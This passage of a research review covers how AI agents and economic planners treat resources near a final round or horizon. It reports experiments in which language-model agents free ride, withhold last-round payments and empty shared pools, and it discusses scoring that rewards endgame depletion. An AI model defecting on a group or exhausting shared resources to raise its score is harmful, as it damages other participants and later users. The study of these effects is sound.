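The same test on a public goods game, with rules like the student game in the previous section, suggests that this was not a calculation about leftover fish. The public goods game has no stock, and a group does best if everyone contributes in every round. The best strategy for a group is therefore to cooperate to the end of the public goods game but empty the fishery in its last round. None of the models' collective strategies showed this pattern overall. Gemini's became less cooperative at the end of both games, while Claude's and GPT's showed no strong drop in cooperation at the end of either.

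Willis and colleagues attribute the late defection to the usual incentive to free ride in a known last round, which exists with or without a stock. One representative selfish strategy from GPT never contributes in the last round of the public goods game, and contributes in the second-to-last round only if every opponent contributed in both of the two rounds before that. The prompt also asks each model to state what its strategy does in the last round, which may have drawn attention to the ending.

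In large groups, free riding caused most of the damage long before the end. Willis and colleagues simulated users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. The resource game's score settled at 0.91 in groups of four but at 0.15 in groups of 64, where it was equivalent to a total catch of about $2.4k$, or less than five rounds of sustainable fishing.

GovSim, a resource game introduced in 2024, normally lasts up to 12 rounds. Five agents harvest privately from a pool of up to 100 units, which collapses if fewer than 5 remain. A pool left half full grows back completely. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 120 rounds. The agents were copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, told to work out a division of labour from their shared situation without communicating.

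In the fishing version, these agents kept the pool full until near the end, when it began to collapse. Yuan and colleagues say that emptying the pool in the final rounds is optimal because preserving it no longer has any value. They interpret these late collapses as successful endgame play, and the earlier collapses under two rival methods as failures.

The same agents also emptied pools by mistake. Half of the runs had ended by round 12 in the grazing version and by round 28 in the pollution version. The agents would harvest sustainably for several rounds and then divide the whole pool among themselves instead of the sustainable half. With around 100 rounds left, they had nothing to gain from this. In the grazing version, a constant chance of about 6 per cent per round of this mistake would be enough to end half the runs by round 12.

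An empty fishing pool is therefore weak evidence that agents have reasoned about a cutoff. The timing is more informative, since a constant rate of mistakes would not leave the pool full for over 100 rounds and then empty it at the end. Running the game for 240 rounds would be a stronger test, because agents responding to the ending should then empty the pool near round 240.

Agents without these instructions made other mistakes. Some asked for half the pool each, which would be right for a single harvester but ruins a pool shared by five. Others predicted that their companions would harvest heavily, so they took more first.

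### When models stop cooperating in the last round

Games without a resource stock can show whether a model responds to a final round at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed gave each player 0.4 tokens. The largest model (32 billion parameters) contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length.

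However, even when the prompt said that the round was the last, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate indefinite games with cooperation but did not reason backward from the final round.

The results also count against the idea that these models simply imitate people. In Teo's human comparison data, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. However, Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models did defect in the last round of finite games, and suggests that reasoning back from the end may appear only in models larger than these.

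*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between recent models in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all their savings with a stated probability. Players who split the target equally would each contribute 2 units per round.

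Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the tenth. Groups of six copies reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, although all of them would have reached it if each copy had repeated its previous payment. The researchers also put different models in the same group. When the pool was one round of equal payments short of the target before the last round, Qwen3-235B withheld its payment in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 0.1 per cent. Groups made up only of Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

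Withholding in the last round was usually a bad choice even for a selfish player, because the consequences came after that round. Suppose a player has already paid 18 units and the other five are about to make their final payments. Paying 2 more leaves the player with 20 units for certain. Paying nothing leaves 22, but the group misses the target. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, those 22 units are worth 19.8 on average, and at 90 per cent they are worth 2.2.

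Qwen3-235B also withheld the final payment alongside five scripted players who had paid their share in every round, so it was probably not withholding because it expected the others to. It skipped the payment just as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so the behaviour depended on the round number. GPT-5.6 Luna skipped mostly when its payment was unnecessary, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped paying once the group had reached the target.

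Qwen3-235B may have picked up the habit from accounts of human games, in which contributions often fall towards the end. Huynh and colleagues recorded the model's choices, which cannot show whether it did. The frequency of the habit varied widely with the wording of the prompt. When they deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, the model contributed an average of 34.7 of its 40 units and its groups reached the target.

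### A king who harvests last

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a game that is closer to the case of a single owner. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they leave each round doubles, up to the original $120. Three "peasants" can take up to $30 each. A "king" then sees how much they took and may take everything that remains.

Every $3 taken earns the taker 1 point. Every dollar left in the pool after the harvest earns 1 point, which the four players split equally. For the king, $3 is therefore worth 1 point if taken, or 0.75 points plus any benefit from regrowth if left. No harvest follows the last round, so a selfish king should take everything in that round. For each $3 taken, the king gains 0.25 points, while the group as a whole loses 2 points.

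Of the six models in Borah's main results, only GPT-4o kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs of this game. The model o3 did so in two runs, and the other four models never did. In the first round, GPT-4o-mini's king typically took about 96 per cent of what the peasants had left.

In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. An optimizer with a known cutoff would behave this way, and the pattern would be hard to explain if the king had not kept track of the final round. The king always moves last, so fear that another player would take the money first can't explain it. But these are only a few runs of two older models, and the king may also have held back earlier to keep the peasants cooperative.

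### Using up a reserve without a known end

Agents can also run down a resource when they do not know when the game will end. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds but did not tell them the number of rounds. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. The researchers warned the agents in the prompt that heavy use of the reserve could reduce everyone's future supply.

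The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round. When it could refill by at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 kept it near or above its starting level.

The agents overused the reserve when it could refill by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round. During the first 12 rounds, their requests averaged 1.21 times that amount. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and over the whole run it averaged 39 to 58 per cent below that level, depending on the model. The agents could have avoided this by using less electricity or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

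Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested users would behave with different discount factors. With a factor of 0.95, even these users would keep the reserve at its most productive level. With 0.90, their average shortfall would be 58 per cent, about the same as that of the worst-performing model. The agents therefore behaved like impatient users, although the prompt contained no instruction to discount the future.

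This depletion can't be a response to a known cutoff, and free riding alone doesn't explain it, since self-interested users who were patient enough would have preserved the reserve. The agents may also have misjudged how the reserve refills, because they saw the expected inflow for each round but not the level at which refilling was fastest. Someone who saw only the depleted reserve in round 24 could easily mistake the depletion for an end effect.

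### What the scores reward

An agent that empties a resource in the last round may be doing exactly what the benchmark rewards. The table compares the scores in three of these games.

| Game | How a group gets the highest total | Value of what remains after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 20-round fishery | Hold back for 19 rounds, then take everything | None |
| GovSim, 12 rounds | Hold back for 11 rounds, then take everything | None |
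| King game, 12 rounds | Take nothing in any round | 1 point per dollar |

In GovSim, five agents who always left half the pool would harvest 600 units in 12 rounds. Emptying the pool in the last round would raise the total to 650, apparently without reducing their survival score. Yuan and colleagues tested one method that emptied the pollution pool in the first round of every game, and they list its survival as 8.3 per cent, or one round out of 12. By the same counting, a group that emptied the pool in round 12 would have survived the whole game.

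Borah reports two scores that can conflict. A group that took nothing would earn the highest possible payoff, 1,440 points, but would score zero for efficiency, which measures how close the group comes to harvesting $60 a round. The energy study partly avoids this problem by reporting the electricity supply and the state of the reserve separately.

These choices matter more if developers use such games for training, because a model rewarded for its total catch would learn to empty the fishery at the end. The same problem would arise in a simulated shop scored on its bank balance on the last day, where the best plan would be to sell off the stock and order nothing new. Counting unsold goods at cost would be a salvage reward, but it could lead to hoarding if many of the goods would never sell.

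### A test with one agent and a successor

All the language-model games described here have several players, so free riding or fear of the other players can usually explain some of the depletion. Giving one agent sole control of the fishery would remove both explanations. The table lists four versions of this test, in which the agent must take either half or all of the fish each round.

| What the agent is told | Choice in the last round that maximizes its score | What the opposite choice would suggest |
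|---|---|---|
| The game has 20 rounds, and the score is its own catch | Take everything | It overlooked the ending or cares about something outside the score |
| The game has a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and the score is its own catch | Take half, because no round is known to be the last | It misunderstood regrowth or the chance of continuing |
| The game has 20 rounds, another agent then takes over, and the score is its own catch | Take everything | It may care about the successor |
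| The game has 20 rounds, another agent then takes over, and the score includes both catches | Take half | It empties resources in last rounds out of habit |

Comparing the first and third versions is the most direct test of how an agent treats a successor. If the agent takes everything in the first but leaves half in the third, the mention of a successor has changed its behaviour. If it leaves half in both, the result is harder to interpret. Researchers could repeat each version with different wording and numbers of rounds, since Qwen3-235B's final-round behaviour was so sensitive to the prompt.

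Asking the agent to explain the rules would catch some misunderstandings, but an agent that explains the rules correctly may still not act on that understanding. Huynh and colleagues asked their models which of two strategies would earn more at different levels of risk. Three of the five models mostly answered correctly, yet contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

An agent that leaves half the fish in the third version gives up about 5 per cent of the catch it was asked to maximize. The user may have wanted this if they own the lake and will need it next year. But if they asked for the largest possible catch knowing this would deplete the lake, the agent has put the successor's interests ahead of its instructions. A test could separate these cases by telling the agent who owns the lake after round 20 and whether the owner has agreed to lose the fish.

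## What later generations inherit and whether ignoring them can be defended

Someone usually owns the resource after the cutoff. If a planning model stops at 2050, for example, people in 2051 inherit whatever the plan has left, and what remains depends on the kind of asset.

| Asset | What an optimizer with a cutoff does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, ore and other exhaustible stocks | Uses them up | Each unit adds to the score only if it comes out in time |
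| Fish, forests and other renewable stocks | Looks after them, then harvests them | Regrowth after the cutoff adds nothing |
| Buildings, machines and soil | Keeps using them but stops repairing them | Late repairs don't pay for themselves in time |
| Knowledge | Leaves it, but stops adding to it | Using knowledge doesn't use it up |
| Debts | Borrows as much as it can | Repayment after the cutoff costs it nothing |
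| Waste | Leaves it untreated | Harm after the cutoff costs it nothing |

The optimizer depletes oil fields and fish stocks, except for what costs too much to extract, and lets bridges deteriorate through neglect. Existing knowledge survives only incidentally, because a thousand engineers can use the same formula without using it up, and erasing it would bring the optimizer no benefit. But a research project that costs £10 million and saves £3 million a year is worth starting only if at least four years remain, so new research stops before the cutoff. Training also stops early. If surgeons take six years to train, a health service with six years left has no reason to admit more students, so its successors inherit good textbooks but must wait six years for any new surgeon to qualify.

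Borrowing before the cutoff raises an optimizer's score, and repaying the debt afterwards doesn't lower it. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, describes a community that gets into debt even without a cutoff, because it discounts later utility faster than interest accumulates. It exhausts its capital and then borrows until the interest leaves it just enough to live on. If it earned 10 units a year and needed 1 to survive, it could pay 9 in interest, which at 5 per cent would support a debt of 180 units. Its later members live at subsistence to pay for what their ancestors consumed.

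Waste can leave later generations with a clean-up bill. Suppose a factory can treat a tonne of waste for £100 or bury it in drums that will leak in 20 years and then cost £1,000 to clean up. A planner with a ten-year horizon buries the waste, and would still do so if the clean-up cost £1 billion. A planner with no cutoff and a 5 per cent discount rate counts the £1,000 as £377 and treats the waste. At 15 per cent, the £1,000 counts as only £61 and the planner buries the waste, but a large enough clean-up cost would change that decision.

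### A century's supply

Suppose that to stay alive, a population needs 1 unit a year of a resource that can't regrow. It has 100 units, enough to last a century. A planner who counts the first ten years equally and ignores the rest spends 10 units a year. People live at ten times the subsistence level for a decade, and in year 11 they have nothing.

Koopmans (1974), in *Proof for a Case Where Discounting Advances the Doomsday*, studies a population like this one but lets the planner count every year in which anyone is alive. The number of people stays constant until the resource runs out, and then everybody dies. Without discounting, the best plan is to consume the same amount $r$ every year. A stock of $R$ units then lasts $R/r$ years, and if $v(r)$ is the utility of a year's consumption, the total is

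$$\frac{R}{r}\, v(r).$$

The planner therefore looks for the level of consumption that yields the most utility per unit of resource. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that Koopmans derives:

$$v(r) = r\,v'(r).$$

For example, let $v(r) = \sqrt{r-1}$, which is zero at the subsistence level. The condition then gives $r = 2$, so the population consumes 2 units a year and lasts 50 years, for a total utility of 50. The ten-year plan yields $10 \times 3 = 30$. Stretching the resource over the full century yields zero, because everyone lives at subsistence.

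If the planner discounts, consumption starts higher and falls over time. It stops falling at 2, because below that level the planner gains more by adding to earlier consumption than by keeping people alive longer.

| Plan | Consumption at the start | Consumption at the end | Years until extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 3.2 | 2.0 | 40 |
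| Discounting at 3% a year | 6.3 | 2.0 | 28 |
| Discounting at 5% a year | 9.8 | 2.0 | 22 |
| Ten-year cutoff, no discounting | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |

A higher discount rate makes consumption fall more steeply and extinction come earlier, which is the result in the paper's title. At 5 per cent, people initially consume almost as much as they do under the ten-year objective, but they survive 12 years longer because they cut back as the resource shrinks.

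These dates depend on a judgement about the value of life. Setting $v$ to zero at subsistence means that a year at that level is worth no more than a year with nobody alive. Koopmans notes that a planner has to choose such a zero point whenever the plan determines how many people live. If every year of life were worth 1 more than in the example, the undiscounted plan would consume about 1.17 units a year and last 85 years.

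Nobody is alive after the last date in this model, so the objective includes everyone who exists. The planner compares the option of having people live in years 51 to 100 with the other options and rejects it, whereas a planner with a ten-year objective never makes that comparison.

### Choosing the last generation

In other models the planner decides how many people to have. In Nakano and Nishimura's *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon* (2016), the planner chooses both the number of generations and the size of each. People work when young and live on their savings when old. They draw on a fixed stock of energy that becomes harder to extract, but each generation also finds ways to use energy more efficiently.

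The planner either maximizes the sum of everyone's lifetime utility, without discounting, or follows the maximin rule, which judges a plan by the utility of its worst-off generation. A computer program solves the problem for many horizons and picks the best.

| Best number of generations | Slow innovation, extraction soon harder | Faster innovation, extraction stays easier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 58 | 390 |
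| Maximin rule | 16 | 30 |

The energy supports about the same total number of people however the planner spreads them, so more generations means fewer people in each. With faster innovation, going from 390 generations to 30 lowers total utility by only about 1 per cent and raises the utility of the worst-off generation by about 5 per cent. The maximin rule doesn't count against a short horizon, since a generation that never exists can't be the worst off.

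In an 80-generation plan with slow innovation, the last 15 or so generations are the worst off under either rule. The last generation also has no one younger to buy its machines when it retires, so its savings shrink by 30 per cent. Nakano and Nishimura chose their parameters for demonstration and found the results very sensitive to the assumptions about technology, so their generation counts aren't forecasts.

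They expect a small population to live on after the energy stock runs out, using wind and water power. In the calculation, however, they set this population to zero and assume that the capital it inherits wouldn't affect its size. The planner's objective therefore leaves these people out, as it would if the horizon were fixed.

Nakano and Nishimura give a moral reason for ending the dynasty in their other model, which has one person per generation. Each generation adds its utility minus a critical level to the total, so a generation below that level reduces the total. Suppose the dynasty has 150 units, no growth and no discounting, and a person reaches the critical level by consuming 1 unit. The best plan has about 55 generations that consume 2.7 units each. If 150 generations shared the units equally, everyone would be exactly at the critical level and the total would be zero. With more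 generations, the total would be negative.

A small difference in growth can determine whether the best dynasty is endless or finite. With a discount factor of 0.992, it is endless if capital grows by 1.2 per cent per generation before consumption, but ends after about 95 generations if capital grows by 1 per cent.

Nakano and Nishimura argue that a cutoff is fairer than gradual discounting because it treats all existing generations equally and avoids lives below the critical level. The argument works only if the planner also decides whether later people will exist. A ministry whose energy model stops at 2050 doesn't prevent anyone from being born in 2051. If its plan leaves people born after 2050 in poverty, a critical-level planner would have to subtract something for each of them, which the ministry's model doesn't do.

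### Does a person's date of birth matter?

Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, list similar views from other economists, including Pigou, Harrod, Solow and Stern. These views rest on the idea that a person's suffering is no less bad because it happens later. A fixed horizon conflicts with this idea more sharply than gradual discounting does, at least for people just past the cutoff.

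Equal treatment can be very demanding, though. Ramsey assumes that there is a highest attainable level of utility, which he calls bliss, and that a community should save until it gets there. In each year,

$$\text{saving} \times \text{utility of one more pound spent} = \text{bliss} - \text{current utility}.$$

In Ramsey's illustration, bliss is 8 and a family has an income of £500. If it spends £200, its utility is 3 and another pound would add about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because $300/60 = 8 - 3$. He admits that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. Someone who finds a saving rate of 60 per cent unreasonable has a reason to give later generations less weight than the present one, but that is very different from giving them no weight.

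For a person who lives a fixed number of years, Ramsey had to specify separately how much capital the person feels it necessary to leave to his heirs. If his life is long enough, the person saves at first and later "splashes", as Ramsey puts it, spending his savings down to that amount. The amount is a terminal constraint that comes from the person's concern for people who live after the horizon.

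Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, turns the complaint about neglecting the future into a formal test. Let $a$ and $b$ be two endless lists of utilities, one number per generation. Write $(a_K, \gamma)$ for the list that follows $a$ up to generation $K$ and some other list $\gamma$ after that. A welfare measure $W$ is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks $a$ above $b$, there is some generation $N$ such that

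$$W(a_K, \gamma) > W(b_K, \sigma) \quad \text{for every } K > N \text{ and all } \gamma, \sigma.$$

In other words, the ranking of two plans depends only on what happens to the first $N$ generations. A fixed horizon meets this definition with $N = T$ for every pair of plans.

Discounting at a constant rate also meets the definition, but $N$ then depends on the plans. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.95$. All the generations after the 59th together have less weight than the first generation alone, so they can't reverse an early lead of one unit of utility. If the lead is a hundredth of a unit, every generation up to the 149th can still matter. Chichilnisky also requires a welfare measure to rise whenever any generation becomes better off. Discounting meets this requirement because its weights never reach zero, but a fixed horizon does not.

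One of her illustrations makes discounting look closer to a cutoff than it is. She writes that at 5 per cent the world's entire output 200 years from now is worth only a few hundred thousand dollars today, about the price of an apartment. At that rate, a dollar 200 years from now is worth about 1/17,000 of a dollar today, so an output of $30 trillion, roughly the world's total when she wrote, would be worth about $1.7 billion. That is very little for a year of the world's output, but it could still justify spending a billion dollars to protect it.

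A measure can also neglect the present. A plan judged only by its long-run average, for example, could score well even if the first thousand generations starved. Chichilnisky therefore scores a plan by adding its discounted utility to a weighted measure of how things turn out in the long run. She proves that, under certain regularity conditions, every measure that avoids both kinds of dictatorship has this form.

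In the fishery, an owner with a discount factor of 0.4 who must take half or all of the fish each round would take them all immediately, because the whole stock is worth $k$ now and conserving it forever is worth only about $0.83k$. Conserving becomes the better choice if the objective also includes the extra term, which is the long-run catch per round, with a weight above one third.

Long-run consumption of the cake is zero under every plan, so the extra term makes no difference, and Chichilnisky reports that the best plan is the same as with ordinary discounting. If people value the remaining stock itself, as they might value a forest they don't cut down, the best plan leaves some of the stock permanently unused. In *Avoiding extinction* (2009), she shows that maximizing her measure is equivalent to maximizing discounted utility subject to a long-run survival constraint.

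### Turning oil into machines

In 1974 Robert Solow asked what the maximin rule would require of a society that uses up exhaustible resources. The rule protects the worst-off generation only among the generations it counts. With a ten-year cutoff, it divides 100 units of cake into ten portions of 10, as undiscounted utility does, and leaves nothing for year 11. Without a cutoff, the worst-off generation gets nothing from the cake under any plan, so the rule can't choose between plans.

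The rule becomes useful when people can replace the resource with something they make. Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, found that an efficient plan keeps consumption per person constant if it invests exactly the rent from the resource in machines and other capital. The rent is what the resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it.

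Suppose a country with a constant population starts with 20 machines and 100 units of oil that cost nothing to extract. If it has $K$ machines and uses oil at a rate of $R$ units a year, its yearly output is

$$Y = K^{0.4} R^{0.2}.$$

With this formula, income from the oil is 20 per cent of output, so the country invests 20 per cent and consumes the rest. The table shows the efficient plan.

| Year | Machines | Oil used per year | Oil left | Consumption per year |
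|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 4.47 | 100 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 2.14 | 69.1 | 3.58 |
| 50 | 64.7 | 0.43 | 30.9 | 3.58 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 0.15 | 18.3 | 3.58 |

The country uses less oil every year and never runs out. Its growing number of machines makes up for the falling oil use, so every generation consumes the same amount. A planner with a ten-year cutoff would use all the oil and stop building machines before the end, so the people of year 11 would get neither.

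The result depends heavily on the formula. Constant consumption can last forever only if the exponent on machines is larger than the exponent on oil. If each machine needed some minimum amount of oil to run, no number of machines could replace it. Hartwick also assumes that machines never wear out.

A country could also follow the rule and still invest too little if the price of oil was too low. In Spiro's model of owners who look 40 years ahead, scarcity added nothing to the oil price until 1998. A country that invested only the rent, the part of the price due to scarcity, would have invested nothing for decades while it used up its oil. The restriction to efficient plans matters because the rent has to reflect the oil's value to everyone who could use it later.

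*Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity* (Hartwick, 1978) extends the rule to renewable stocks, so a community can run down a fishery if it invests the net value of what it has lost. Some people will think this permits too much. Chichilnisky asks whether replacing every tree on the planet with equally valuable capital would be sustainable, and expects many people, but few economists, to disagree strongly that it would be. Another drawback of maximin is that a society that starts out poor has no reason to become richer, because the sacrifice would make the first generation even worse off.

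### Reasons to stop counting

Planners' best reason for using a cutoff is probably that they know little about the distant future. According to Dutta, Chakravarty accepted the theoretical case for planning a nation's economy without a final date. He still preferred a finite horizon in practice because of politics and because planners don't know what technologies and preferences people will have. But he wanted the plan to require a stock of capital at the end, so later people would still inherit something.

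Uncertainty reduces the value of leaving some of the resource, and the planner can calculate by how much. In the ten-year cake problem with a terminal value of $10 \ln R$, the best plan leaves 50 of the 100 units. Now suppose the successors may discover a substitute that makes the cake worthless to them.

| Chance that successors will need the cake | Units left for them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 50% | 33 |
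| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1 |
| Fixed horizon with no terminal value | 0 |

Even a planner who is 90 per cent sure that nobody will need the cake should leave 9 units. Leaving nothing is right only if the planner is certain that the successors won't need the cake, or doesn't care whether they do. The same applies if the planner is unsure whether there will be any successors. Cai and Nitta quote Stern's view that only this kind of uncertainty justifies discounting later people's welfare.

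Ramsey thought the most serious omission from his own theory was that wars and earthquakes can destroy what people save. If a dam has a one in five chance of being destroyed before the cutoff, its builders should count only four fifths of its value after the cutoff. The risk also varies between assets. Bombs that destroy a refinery may leave the oil underground untouched, so fear of war can be a reason to invest less in refineries and leave more oil in the ground.

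The British Treasury's discount rate is based partly on expected growth, which is a better argument for discounting future people's money than for ignoring the people themselves. With logarithmic utility, a pound is worth a tenth as much to someone who consumes ten times as much. At 2 per cent growth a year, people would take 116 years to become that rich, and the weight on their money would shrink over that time without reaching zero.

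The argument also assumes that the growth will happen. People expect their grandchildren to be richer partly because each generation has left the next more machines, buildings and knowledge. A plan that stops investing before the cutoff removes some of that growth, so a planner can't cite the growth as a reason for stopping. If the plan makes later people poorer than us, the same reasoning implies that an extra pound should count for more if it goes to them than if it goes to us.

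Planners also have limited authority over their successors. Ramsey had to assume that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. Without that assumption, a generation that cares about its grandchildren has less reason to save, because its children might spend everything. Suppose the first of three generations has 90 units, cares equally about all three, and measures each generation's utility as the square root of its consumption. If it could control later consumption, it would give each generation 30 units and so pass on 60. If it knows that the second generation will consume whatever it receives, it still passes on 45, half of what it has, but the third generation gets nothing.

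Even if a government has to represent only today's voters, much as a fishing company answers to its shareholders, it may still have reason to conserve, because many voters care about their children and most players in the voting experiment chose to leave enough for strangers. Emptying a lake also restricts later generations more than leaving it full does, since they could still decide to empty a full lake but couldn't bring back fish that no longer exist.

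The remaining defence is that equal weights over an endless future can leave a planner with no best plan, as Gale's undiscounted cake shows. Chichilnisky explains that $N$ generations can each have a weight of $1/N$, but every weight shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Population growth makes the problem worse. In a talk printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans avoided discounting by counting the average person's welfare in each year. When he weighted it by an ever-growing population instead, he found he was "forced to discriminate" against later people by discounting.

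This is a good reason to doubt that a planner can always weight everyone equally. It supports a small discount much better than it supports a cutoff. With a discount factor of 0.999, the endless cake has a best plan, which is to eat a tenth of a unit in the first year and a thousandth of the remaining cake every year after that. Some undiscounted problems also have a best plan. Cai and Nitta prove this for growth models that meet two fairly general conditions. In the example based on Koopmans, requiring a minimum amount each year was enough to produce a best plan that lasts 50 years.

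Even when no plan is best, some are clearly better than others. With a square-root utility, for example, a longer plan for eating Gale's cake always beats a shorter one, so the lack of a best plan does not justify finishing the cake in ten years.
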